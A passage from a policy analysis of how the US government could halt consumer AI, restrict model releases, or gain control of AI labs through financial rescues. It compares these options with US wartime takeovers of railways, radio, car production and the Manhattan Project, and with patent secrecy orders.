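The statute provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not clearly do so when the government only closes one. A bill from Rep. Eshoo's office, the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would have compensated both providers and their customers for a shutdown, but Congress did not pass it.

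Shutting down every consumer chatbot would also face a strong free-speech challenge. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it blocked too much lawful speech. A chatbot shutdown would affect far more people, and the government would have to explain why a narrower order would not work.

### A new licensing law

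Congress could remove much of the doubt by requiring labs to get a licence before they release a model. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, sees a "near certainty" that Congress will pass some law on AI labs (Hundt, 2026, *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act*). Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

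These proposals concern the safety of particular models. To end consumer AI altogether, Congress would have to ban labs from serving the public, or let an agency reject every application.

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such laws to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A licensing law with technical standards and a right of appeal might meet those requirements. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as the lab's speech, but users could also claim a right to receive information.

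A ban on public chatbots would be much harder to defend. The government would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. But the Court relied on the risk that a foreign adversary could collect Americans' data, and that reasoning would not easily apply to an American lab.

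### What each order would stop

Officials would probably start with the labs, because orders to a few companies would stop most consumer AI. A lab can switch off its own apps and its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The June order showed that this takes only hours.

The government would need to issue separate orders to cloud providers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to frontier models through their own platforms. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models. The government could also tell cloud companies not to rent chips for public chatbots, but that would be harder to enforce because a server running a public chatbot can look much like one running a company's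 internal tool.

Ordering app stores to remove a chatbot would achieve less. It would stop new downloads and updates, but installed apps would keep working as long as the lab's servers responded, and people could also use the chatbot in a web browser. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their US stores for almost a month in early 2025, but people who already had the app could use it for most of that time.

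Services run from abroad would be even harder to stop, because a foreign company with no US business can ignore an American order. The government could tell internet providers to block these services, but users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Blocking would deter casual users more than determined ones. Some people who lost American services would switch to foreign models.

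### Models people have already downloaded

Open-weight models would limit any halt because people who have downloaded the weights can run them without the developer's help, and no company can switch them off remotely. The government could order American websites to remove the files, but copies would remain on private computers and foreign sites. To go further, it would have to ban possession and search people's machines.

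The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at about three months in October 2025.

The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends mainly on the model's size. In November 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. If each weight is compressed to four bits, a model of that size takes up about 14 gigabytes. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights and take up about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. They need a server with several data-centre chips, which a company or university can afford but most households cannot.

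A halt would therefore leave ordinary users with weaker models, while organisations with their own servers could stay closer to the frontier. The gap would widen unless developers abroad kept releasing new weights.

### Separating consumers from businesses

Labs serve individuals and companies with the same models, often from the same data centres. Anthropic restored Fable 5 at once on its general chatbot, its coding and office tools, and the platform other companies build on. A tutoring app for schoolchildren may be a lab's business customer, while a plumber who writes quotes with a personal subscription looks like a consumer. Individuals could avoid an order based on account type by registering as businesses, while an order based on use would require labs to inspect and sort people's requests.

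A government could avoid this problem by cutting everyone off and readmitting only the organisations it approves. That would be easier to enforce, but small businesses would lose service until someone had vetted them.

A halt would affect many people and businesses. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached "hundreds of millions" of people. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and a million business customers the following month. The IT company Tata Consultancy Services plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and DXC, another IT company, plans to build it into systems used by banks and airlines.

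These figures don't measure how much users depend on AI. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would lose little, while a company whose software calls a model all day might have to stop work. Greenberg Traurig warned that even switching to another model can require new tests and legal checks.

Consumers would lose the service, businesses would pay to replace it, and labs and their investors would lose revenue. The companies could afford to sue, and a firm called Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in court within two weeks. The government also has reasons to be careful. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry.

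Public reaction is harder to predict. Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI and data centres in the November midterm elections, so a halt might be more popular than you would expect from the number of users. But voters who dislike data centres may still object to losing a chatbot they use every day.

### Milder restrictions

The mildest option is to delay a model's release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a short list of trusted partners at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, informed employees that officials would decide separately on each customer's access. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security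 concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the request followed an executive order that asked some labs to voluntarily submit new models for review.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the partners got it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). OpenAI accepted the delay but opposes making such previews a permanent requirement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the government decides.

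Labs themselves have also delayed models. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a new model while it worked on safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking. It also limited its employees' use of the model. Such delays cost a lab some revenue, but its existing products stay on sale.

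A stricter option is to limit a model to approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos. After the June order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some selected customers about a week before it restored Fable 5 to the public, according to Baran (2026). A government could make that arrangement permanent by reserving the newest models for agencies and vetted companies and leaving older ones for everyone else.

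A cap on capability lets the public use a new model but blocks certain tasks. Fable 5 returned in July with extra safeguards that passed some cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Caps work only as well as their filters, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build filters that can't be bypassed.

The best choice depends on why the government is acting. Any of these restrictions could reduce the risk of the newest models being misused, while the public kept older or more limited versions. The restrictions would help much less if the government wanted chips for a military programme, because people would keep using compute on the models still available. Freeing that compute would require a halt to consumer AI or severe rationing.

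## How could a financial downturn lead to state control?

A financial downturn could lead a lab's owners to consent to government control. A lab running out of money might accept conditions it would fight in court today, and a voluntary deal would spare the government most of the compensation that a seizure requires. As of early December 2026, the labs can still raise very large sums. But the companies that build and rent out data centres have borrowed heavily, and the cost of insuring some of their debt has reached record levels.

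### From falling valuations to a rescue

The trouble would probably start with investors losing faith in future growth. When a lab's valuation falls, its existing owners have to give up a larger part of the company to raise the same amount. To raise $20 billion, a lab worth $1.25 trillion has to sell shares worth 1.6% of its valuation, while a lab worth $375 billion has to sell 5.3%. Owners could accept that, but the greater danger is that investors stop buying shares at any price.

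Data-centre companies would struggle when their loans fell due, because they usually repay old loans with new ones. Suppose a company owes $10 billion at 6% interest and earns $1 billion a year after running costs. It pays $600 million in interest and has $400 million left. If the loan falls due during a crash and new lenders want 12%, the interest rises to $1.2 billion, which the company can't pay from its earnings even if every customer still pays its rent. Lenders would also worry about their collateral, because AI chips lose value as newer ones arrive.

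A failure could then spread through compute contracts, many of which require a lab to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while the company expected to end that year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. The Wall Street Journal had reported that $300 billion of the spending would go to the cloud company Oracle over about five years. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose income it needs to service its debts. If a cloud company failed first, the labs renting from it could lose compute. The most exposed companies are standalone labs and indebted cloud providers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses.

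A lab in this position would first look for a merger, a new investor or lower rents. Bankruptcy would also give the lab more time, because US law stops most creditors from collecting while a company reorganises and keeps operating. Officials would be most likely to step in if they thought bankruptcy was too slow or dangerous, perhaps because the military relied on the lab or a foreign buyer wanted its weights.

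The government would then decide what to ask for in return, and a lab about to miss payroll could hardly refuse. The government could settle for repayment with interest, or it could demand shares, board seats, priority access to the lab's compute or a say in its research.

### The debt behind AI

According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated in late November that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK.

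The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, of which bonds are only a part, at more than $4 trillion. Often a separate company, set up for one project, borrows the money to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler promises to lease the building or cover some of the losses. The debt may then not appear in the hyperscaler's accounts, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the hyperscaler could owe in a crisis.

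The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular partly because suppliers fund their own customers. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia chips. The Bank warns that such links make stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

Some signs of stress were already visible. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that in October investors were buying protection against defaults by Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. They did this with credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. On 25 November the premium for CoreWeave reached 15.34% of the insured debt per year. Premiums for Oracle and Nvidia also hit records, according to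 the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *AI债务风险骤升* (2026).

Under the common assumption that investors recover 40% of their money after a default, CoreWeave's 15.34% premium implies a yearly default risk of about 26% (15.34 ÷ 60). The real risk is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking it on and nervous buyers push the price up. Still, a company that had to borrow at a rate near that premium would struggle to refinance.

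Lenders have also become more selective. QTS, a data-centre operator backed by the investment firm Blackstone, cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million in November. Some investors wanted a higher return and others already held a lot of QTS debt, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). QTS could still borrow, but Blackstone chose to borrow less rather than pay more.

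The evidence from the labs is mixed. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing and sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. After a sell-off in AI shares, it settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The lower valuation is still well above OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March.

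Anthropic did better, raising $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, though prices later partly recovered. Investors were nervous about AI but were still funding the leading labs.

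### What each kind of rescue would give the government

| Form of rescue | What the government provides | Control it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders if the lab can't | Whatever conditions it writes into the agreement |
| Equity | Cash or a loan, in return for shares | Anything from no vote to the power to choose the board |
| Conservatorship | Management of the failing firm, usually with cash | All the powers of directors and shareholders |
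| Purchase out of bankruptcy | Money for the assets it wants | Ownership, without most of the old debts |

A loan guarantee costs the government nothing at first and leaves the owners in charge, but it can change how a company behaves. In 1979 Congress authorised $1.5 billion of guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler and required concessions from its workers and lenders. The government also received the right to buy Chrysler shares. In a similar deal with an AI lab, officials could demand priority access for the military without the government owning any of the lab.

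The rights attached to an equity stake matter more than its size. A government with 10% of the shares and a veto over important decisions may have more influence than one with 30% and no vote.

In a conservatorship, a government agency runs a failing firm while the shareholders keep their shares. This is closer to state direction than the other forms are. However, US law provides it for banks and certain mortgage companies, so Congress would have to extend it to AI labs.

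A government could fully nationalise a lab by buying it out of bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can sell its assets free of most old claims, so a government-backed buyer could acquire the lab's weights, code and trade secrets in one transaction. The buyer could also take over the compute contracts it wanted and leave the rest. However, Google or Microsoft might outbid it, and researchers could resign before the sale closed.

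The government has less freedom to arrange such deals than it had in 2008. After the financial crisis, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to rescue a single failing company, and the Treasury's main bailout fund stopped making new commitments in 2010. The Defense Production Act still allows loans and loan guarantees, but its funding is far less than a leading lab would need. A large rescue would almost certainly require a new law.

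### Four earlier rescues

| Company | Public money | Government stake | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrail | About $7 billion | 85% | 1976–1987 | Sold for about $1.9 billion |
| AIG | Up to about $182 billion committed | About 80%, later 92% | 2008–2012 | Gain of $22.7 billion, by the Treasury's count |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | About $191 billion drawn | Preferred shares, and rights to 79.9% of the common stock | From 2008 | More than $300 billion paid to the Treasury; no exit by the end of 2025 |
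| General Motors | About $49.5 billion | 61% | 2009–2013 | Loss of more than $10 billion |

After the Penn Central railway collapsed in 1970, Congress created Conrail to take over Penn Central and several other bankrupt lines in the north-east, but Conrail did not start running trains until April 1976. The government spent years in court over what it owed for the old railways, and Penn Central's estate settled for about $2.1 billion. Conrail became profitable in the early 1980s, after Congress loosened railway regulation, and the government sold its shares to the public in 1987.

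The rescue of AIG, an insurer, was much faster. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion, on condition that the government received almost 80% of the company. AIG's chief executive lost his job as part of the deal. A former shareholder sued, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Fed had no legal power to demand the shares. But he awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, leaving its shares worthless. An appeals court threw out the claim two years later because it belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders. A lab's investors could face the same problem if they accepted a rescue and sued afterwards.

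Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, show how long a temporary arrangement can last. In September 2008, their regulator put both into conservatorship under a law less than six weeks old and replaced their chief executives. From 2012 the government took nearly all their profits. Shareholders sued, but in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the law let the regulator put the public's interests ahead of theirs. A similar law for AI could let officials run a lab for public purposes for many years without buying it.

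The US government used its power over General Motors to make the company viable and then mostly stood back. The Obama administration forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June, and by 10 July a new company owned mainly by the government had bought its best assets. The Treasury said it would vote only on major issues such as choosing directors, and President Obama said he had no interest in running GM. The company kept selling cars to the public throughout.

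### Public stakes without a crash

The government has recently become more willing to own parts of companies that aren't failing. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. According to Intel, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which would make selling them more expensive for Intel.

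When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. A golden share in an AI lab could let a president block a foreign sale without spending public money.

When President Trump raised the idea of stakes in the labs in June 2026, he said the public would become partners in the AI revolution. Lichtenberg notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had argued for partial public ownership days earlier. Their support suggests that stakes could attract votes from both parties, but neither argument was about military use of the labs.

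The 15% limit in the pending Defense Production Act bill would not have stopped the Intel deal, which used other funds. Congress could also override the limit in a rescue law.

The government can also influence a company without holding a controlling stake in it. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive. The company later referred to reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. On 17 November its chairman told investors that Nvidia did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back.

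President Trump had called publicly for Huang's return, and Semafor reported that he also phoned into a board meeting to argue for it. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the White House communications director said Trump was "totally involved". Nvidia said that advice from senior officials had convinced the board that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

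It is hard to tell how much the president's pressure mattered. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned, so the directors also had a strong commercial reason to reverse their decision. But federal authorities were investigating Nvidia's business practices at the time, and the company needs government licences to sell its best chips in China. Its directors therefore had reasons to listen to the president even though he had no vote. Trump's motives seem to have been economic. According to PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), he had staked the country's growth on AI. A president who intervenes over one executive for that reason might well intervene if a leading lab were about to fail.

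### What a lab would cost after a crash

A crash could make a government takeover of OpenAI much cheaper. If the company's $1.25 trillion valuation fell by 70%, it would be worth roughly $375 billion, a quarter less than in October 2025. That would be a severe fall, but the Nasdaq index fell by about 78% after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000.

| Share of OpenAI acquired | Cost at $1.25 trillion | Cost after a 70% fall |
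|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, as at Intel | $124 billion | $37 billion |
| 79.9%, the AIG benchmark | $999 billion | $300 billion |
| 100% | $1.25 trillion | $375 billion |

These figures assume the government pays the market price for existing shares. It would also be responsible for a company with large compute commitments and would need to fund the next models.

Even after the fall, buying the whole company would cost about twice the government's peak commitment to AIG. If the government borrowed $375 billion at 5%, it would owe almost $19 billion a year in interest. Owners forced to sell would argue that a panic price understated the lab's value. They would have a stronger case if the government's threats had caused the fall, because courts generally ignore price changes caused by the plan to take the property.

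A rescue could cost much less than these figures. The Fed obtained its AIG stake as a condition of a loan, which AIG repaid. A lab with no other source of cash might accept similar terms, and the government would then gain control for the cost of keeping the lab in business. A funding crisis is therefore a more realistic route to control than a fall in share prices alone, because a lab with plenty of cash could lose 70% of its value and still refuse to sell.

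### Why a rescue might stop short of a takeover

When governments rescue companies, they usually aim to return them to private ownership. Conrail, AIG and General Motors all did return, and they kept serving the public while the government was in charge. A government that rescued an AI lab would also have a financial reason to keep its consumer products going, since subscriptions would help repay the public money and ending them would reduce the value of the government's shares. Officials who wanted to stop consumer AI would need a reason that outweighed that loss, such as a war or a severe shortage of compute.

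Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a partial exception. The government took control of the companies to stabilise them, but officials then used them to help struggling homeowners and support the housing market. Similarly, officials might rescue a lab for financial reasons, and a later administration could use the same board seats or loan conditions to redirect its research.

A crash would also strain the government's finances. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is leaving governments less able to respond to shocks, and that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. In 2008 frightened investors bought US government bonds, which made it cheaper for the government to borrow. That might happen again, but the Bank says investors with heavy losses on shares could also sell government debt to raise cash.

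Politicians in both parties dislike bailouts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She soon said the word had muddied her point, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then at the White House, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

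Sacks's argument works well if one lab gets into trouble through its own mistakes, because customers could switch to a rival and another company could buy the lab's chips at a discount. The argument works less well if a fall in AI investment hits all the standalone labs and their cloud suppliers at once, since the remaining buyers might be a few very large technology companies. Competition regulators might object to them buying the labs, and the government could decide that a temporary public stake was better.

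Opposition to bailouts can also weaken quickly in a crisis. The House rejected the $700 billion bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. In December the Senate blocked a rescue for the carmakers, so President Bush lent them money from the bank rescue fund. A president could not do that today without a similar fund.

If Congress did act, public anger might push it towards government ownership. Sanders supported the Intel stake, arguing that taxpayers deserve a return when they help a company. Some Republicans objected, including Senator Rand Paul, who called it a step towards socialism. Lichtenberg describes strong hostility to AI companies among Trump's supporters, who probably wouldn't accept a loan that left executives and shareholders untouched. To win enough votes, the bill's sponsors might have to give the government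 shares and a say in how the lab is run.

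## What happened when governments took over industries in wartime?

In the two world wars the US government ran the railways, closed private radio stations, stopped the production of cars and built the atomic bomb. Most of these industries were back in private hands within two years after the fighting ended. Government control usually raised the output of things that engineers already knew how to make. Its effect on invention varied more, and depended heavily on whether the government paid inventors or barred them from disclosing their work.

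| Industry | What the government did | Period | Closest case for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Rented the lines and ran them | 1917–1920 | State direction, but with public service continuing |
| Radio | Took over or closed private stations | 1917–1920 | State direction |
| Passenger cars | Stopped production and ordered arms from the same firms | 1942–1945 | State direction |
| Penicillin | Helped firms expand and served the armed forces first | 1943–1945 | Priority access |
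| Synthetic rubber | Owned the plants and hired companies to run them | 1942–1955 | Full nationalisation, with private operators |
| Atomic bomb | Owned the plants, materials and patents | 1942–1946 | Full nationalisation |

### The railways

By late 1917, war freight had jammed the eastern railways. President Wilson put the railways under federal control on 28 December, using a power Congress had granted the year before. Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the lines without taking ownership of them. It also suspended the competition laws that had stopped railways from pooling their traffic.

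In March 1918, Congress set the rent for the railways at the owners' average net operating income over the previous three years, according to Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S.* In the same law, Congress promised to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On This Day, Woodrow Wilson Seizes the Nation's Railroads*. Because the owners were guaranteed an income and promised their railways back, they had little reason to fight the takeover in court.

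The new managers cut nonessential passenger trains and ordered more than 100,000 freight and passenger cars and 1,930 steam engines to standard designs, at a cost of $380 million (*U.S. Government Takes Over Control of Nation's Railroads*). About two million railway workers got an eight-hour day, and most got higher wages. Traffic moved again, but costs rose faster than fares and freight rates, and taxpayers covered a shortfall of about $1.1 billion. Martorelli (2024) calls the 26 months of control "reasonably successful, but nonetheless controversial".

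The US government returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, sixteen months after the armistice, and guaranteed their profits for another six months. In the Second World War it left the railways to their managers, except for three weeks in the winter of 1943–44, when the Army took formal control to prevent a strike.

Under the railway formula, the owners of an AI lab that had lost money for three years would receive nothing, because the lab would have no net operating income to guarantee. They would want compensation for expected growth, and would have much more reason to sue than the railways' shareholders did.

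### Radio

Radio is the closest precedent for stopping public use of a new technology. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Wilson told the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest, according to the order quoted by CIMSEC, a naval policy group. All amateur and commercial use stopped on 7 April, according to White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*. A newspaper reported on 16 April that the Navy had ordered owners to dismantle every non-government station or lose their equipment (Utah Digital Newspapers).

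Local police did much of the enforcement. In Buffalo, New York, they and the county sheriff had closed over 300 amateur stations by mid-April, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*. The city's commercial station later reopened under Navy censorship. The magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback protested that amateurs could help catch spies (Gernsback, 1917), but they stayed off the air until 1919.

Radio technology advanced quickly during the war. Before then, patents had held American radio back. Marconi had the most powerful transmitters, while a rival, NESCO, held the patents on a better way of receiving signals, according to FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*. No company could legally build the best complete system. American research on radio equipment had almost stopped early in the decade, according to a Navy history on United States Early Radio History.

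During World War I, the US government accepted liability for patent infringement, so manufacturers could use each other's inventions in military equipment. Congress wrote this protection into law in 1918, and it remains in force as 28 U.S.C. 1498. With patents effectively pooled and the military buying in bulk, engineers made rapid progress, including on voice communication with aircraft.

So a government shut out civilian radio users and the technology still improved. But most of those users were hobbyists, a few thousand of whom had transmitting licences, and the large radio firms did not depend on their money. The leading AI labs also have fewer patent disputes for a government to resolve, and it could pool their methods only if the labs' staff explained them to competitors.

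After the war the Navy asked Congress for a permanent government monopoly of radio. It didn't get one, but it still influenced who controlled the industry. British Marconi offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 of its high-power transmitters and wanted exclusive use of the design (Howeth, 1963, *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*). Navy officers objected to British control. General Electric instead set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought Marconi's American business and let a naval officer attend its board meetings.

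### The end of car production in 1942

During the Second World War, the US government stopped almost all consumer car production. It froze sales of new cars at the start of January 1942, and the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilisation, ordered manufacturers to stop making them by 10 February. Officials rationed the unsold cars, about half a million, to doctors, police officers and other essential users.

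| Year | Passenger cars made in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 3.78 million |
| 1942 | 223,000 |
| 1943 | 139 |
| 1944 | 610 |
| 1945 | 70,000 |
| 1946 | 2.15 million |
| 1947 | 3.56 million |
| 1948 | 3.91 million |

The board controlled the car companies' supplies of steel and rubber but did not take over the companies. The armed forces gave them more work than they had lost. The industry made tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines worth about $29 billion, roughly a fifth of the country's war production.

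Switching to military production took time even when the design was finished. In spring 1941, Ford began building a factory at Willow Run, Michigan, to make a bomber that another company had designed. The factory produced its first complete bomber in autumn 1942 and did not reach its peak rate of about one an hour until 1944. A data centre could switch much faster, because the same chips can serve the public one week and train a military model the next.

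Civilian car production restarted before the war ended. The board allowed companies to build a limited number of cars from July 1945, and Ford finished its first within days. Strikes and shortages then slowed the industry, and output did not pass the 1941 level until 1948. Most cars sold in 1946 were 1942 models with small changes. The companies had kept their factories and customers but lost several years of work on new designs.

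A halt to consumer AI would hurt users sooner than the wartime halt to car production did. Americans could keep driving the cars they already owned, though with rationed petrol and tyres, whereas chatbot users would lose access as soon as the lab turned off its servers. Restarting would be easier than in the car industry, since a lab could put its old models back online within hours. But its civilian products might not have improved during the halt, just as cars did not during the war.

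### Penicillin and synthetic rubber

Some wartime programmes left much more of the work to private companies. In 1941, laboratories made barely enough penicillin to treat a few patients. Scientists at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked out how to grow the mould in deep tanks, and the War Production Board chose about twenty companies to make the drug. The companies paid for most of the new plants, helped by generous tax write-offs, and the government paid for the rest.

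US penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The armed forces were supplied first, and a committee rationed the small civilian supply. Civilian hospitals got more from spring 1944, and the War Production Board lifted the restrictions in March 1945, before the war in Europe ended. This is the most encouraging precedent for priority access because companies competed, the military got what it needed, and the public waited less than two years.

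The government went further with synthetic rubber and owned most of the industry. Japan had captured the plantations that supplied most of America's natural rubber, so the government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants and hired oil, chemical and tyre companies to run them. The companies shared their patents. Output grew from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1945. However, the main product was a version of a rubber that German chemists had already developed. The government also did not sell most of the plants until 1955.

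### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the precedent people most often apply to AI. The Army put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, and his staff tested a bomb in July 1945. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of that year, and spending in its most expensive year was about 0.4% of national output.

The same share of today's US economy would be roughly $125 billion, less than the $175 billion a year that OpenAI's compute commitments of late 2025 imply on average.

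At its peak, in mid-1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. Most of them built or ran the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the weapons, received only about 4% of the money. Private firms did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Chrysler made equipment for separating uranium. But the state was in charge. It seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, according to an article in the South China Morning Post.

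The work required research as well as production. Nobody was sure which method of making bomb material would succeed, so Groves paid for several at once. In summer 1944, tests showed that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, and Los Alamos reorganised around a much harder one. This shows that a state programme can do research quickly, but this one had unusual advantages. Physicists had published the basic discovery of fission before the war, the goal never changed, and a single test would show whether the team had reached it.

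Groves's secrecy rule was that people should know only what they needed for their own job. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won an exception for his scientists, who met every week to discuss the whole problem. Elsewhere the rule could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium unsafely because nobody had told them enough physics to see the risk. Los Alamos had to send him to explain the danger.

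The secrecy also failed to keep out the Soviet Union, the most important rival after the war. Spies at Los Alamos were sending details of the bomb to Moscow before Vice-President Truman learned of it on becoming president. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Secrecy orders and research contracts

The best evidence on how wartime control affects later invention comes from two studies of patents. One, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), examined orders that forbade inventors to disclose their inventions.

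Under a law of July 1940, a patent examiner who saw a possible defence use for an invention could send the application to a special office. Staff from four agencies reviewed it, and if any agency recommended secrecy, the government issued an order. The patent office then stopped work on the application, and the inventor could not publish the invention or appeal. The government issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In computing and communications, a category that included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third at the height of the war. Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945, though most patents on nuclear energy stayed secret.

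Gross compared inventions that had been kept secret for different lengths of time, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with ordinary patents would not have worked. Secrecy had a common end date, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. If secrecy held back later work, later patents should have cited the early group less often, relative to ordinary patents of the same type and year.

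Patent secrecy reduced follow-on invention among firms without government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for the general difference between the two years. The gap came mainly from inventions made three or four years after the original patent and then faded, so Gross thinks the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but that inventors did not forget the originals. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could more easily get permission to share their work with military suppliers.

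Firms with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of this effect. Patent data cannot show whether some firms kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross points out that if they had, large firms should have reacted most, whereas they reacted least.

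Product catalogues from the chemical company DuPont suggest that secrecy delayed sales too. About 10% of the new chemical terms in ordinary wartime patents appeared in its catalogues, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The orders did keep inventions secret. Words that first appeared in secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945. A government that wanted to keep AI methods from rivals could reasonably cite this result. Secrecy might do more harm in AI, where a delay of several years would cover many generations of models. But the leading labs already keep many of their methods secret, so an order would keep less knowledge from the public than one did in 1940.

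The other study, *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), found that wartime research spending by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) helped to create clusters of high-technology invention, business and employment, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. The OSRD signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth about $536 million, with companies and universities. It usually let the contractors keep their patents, while the government received a licence to use them.

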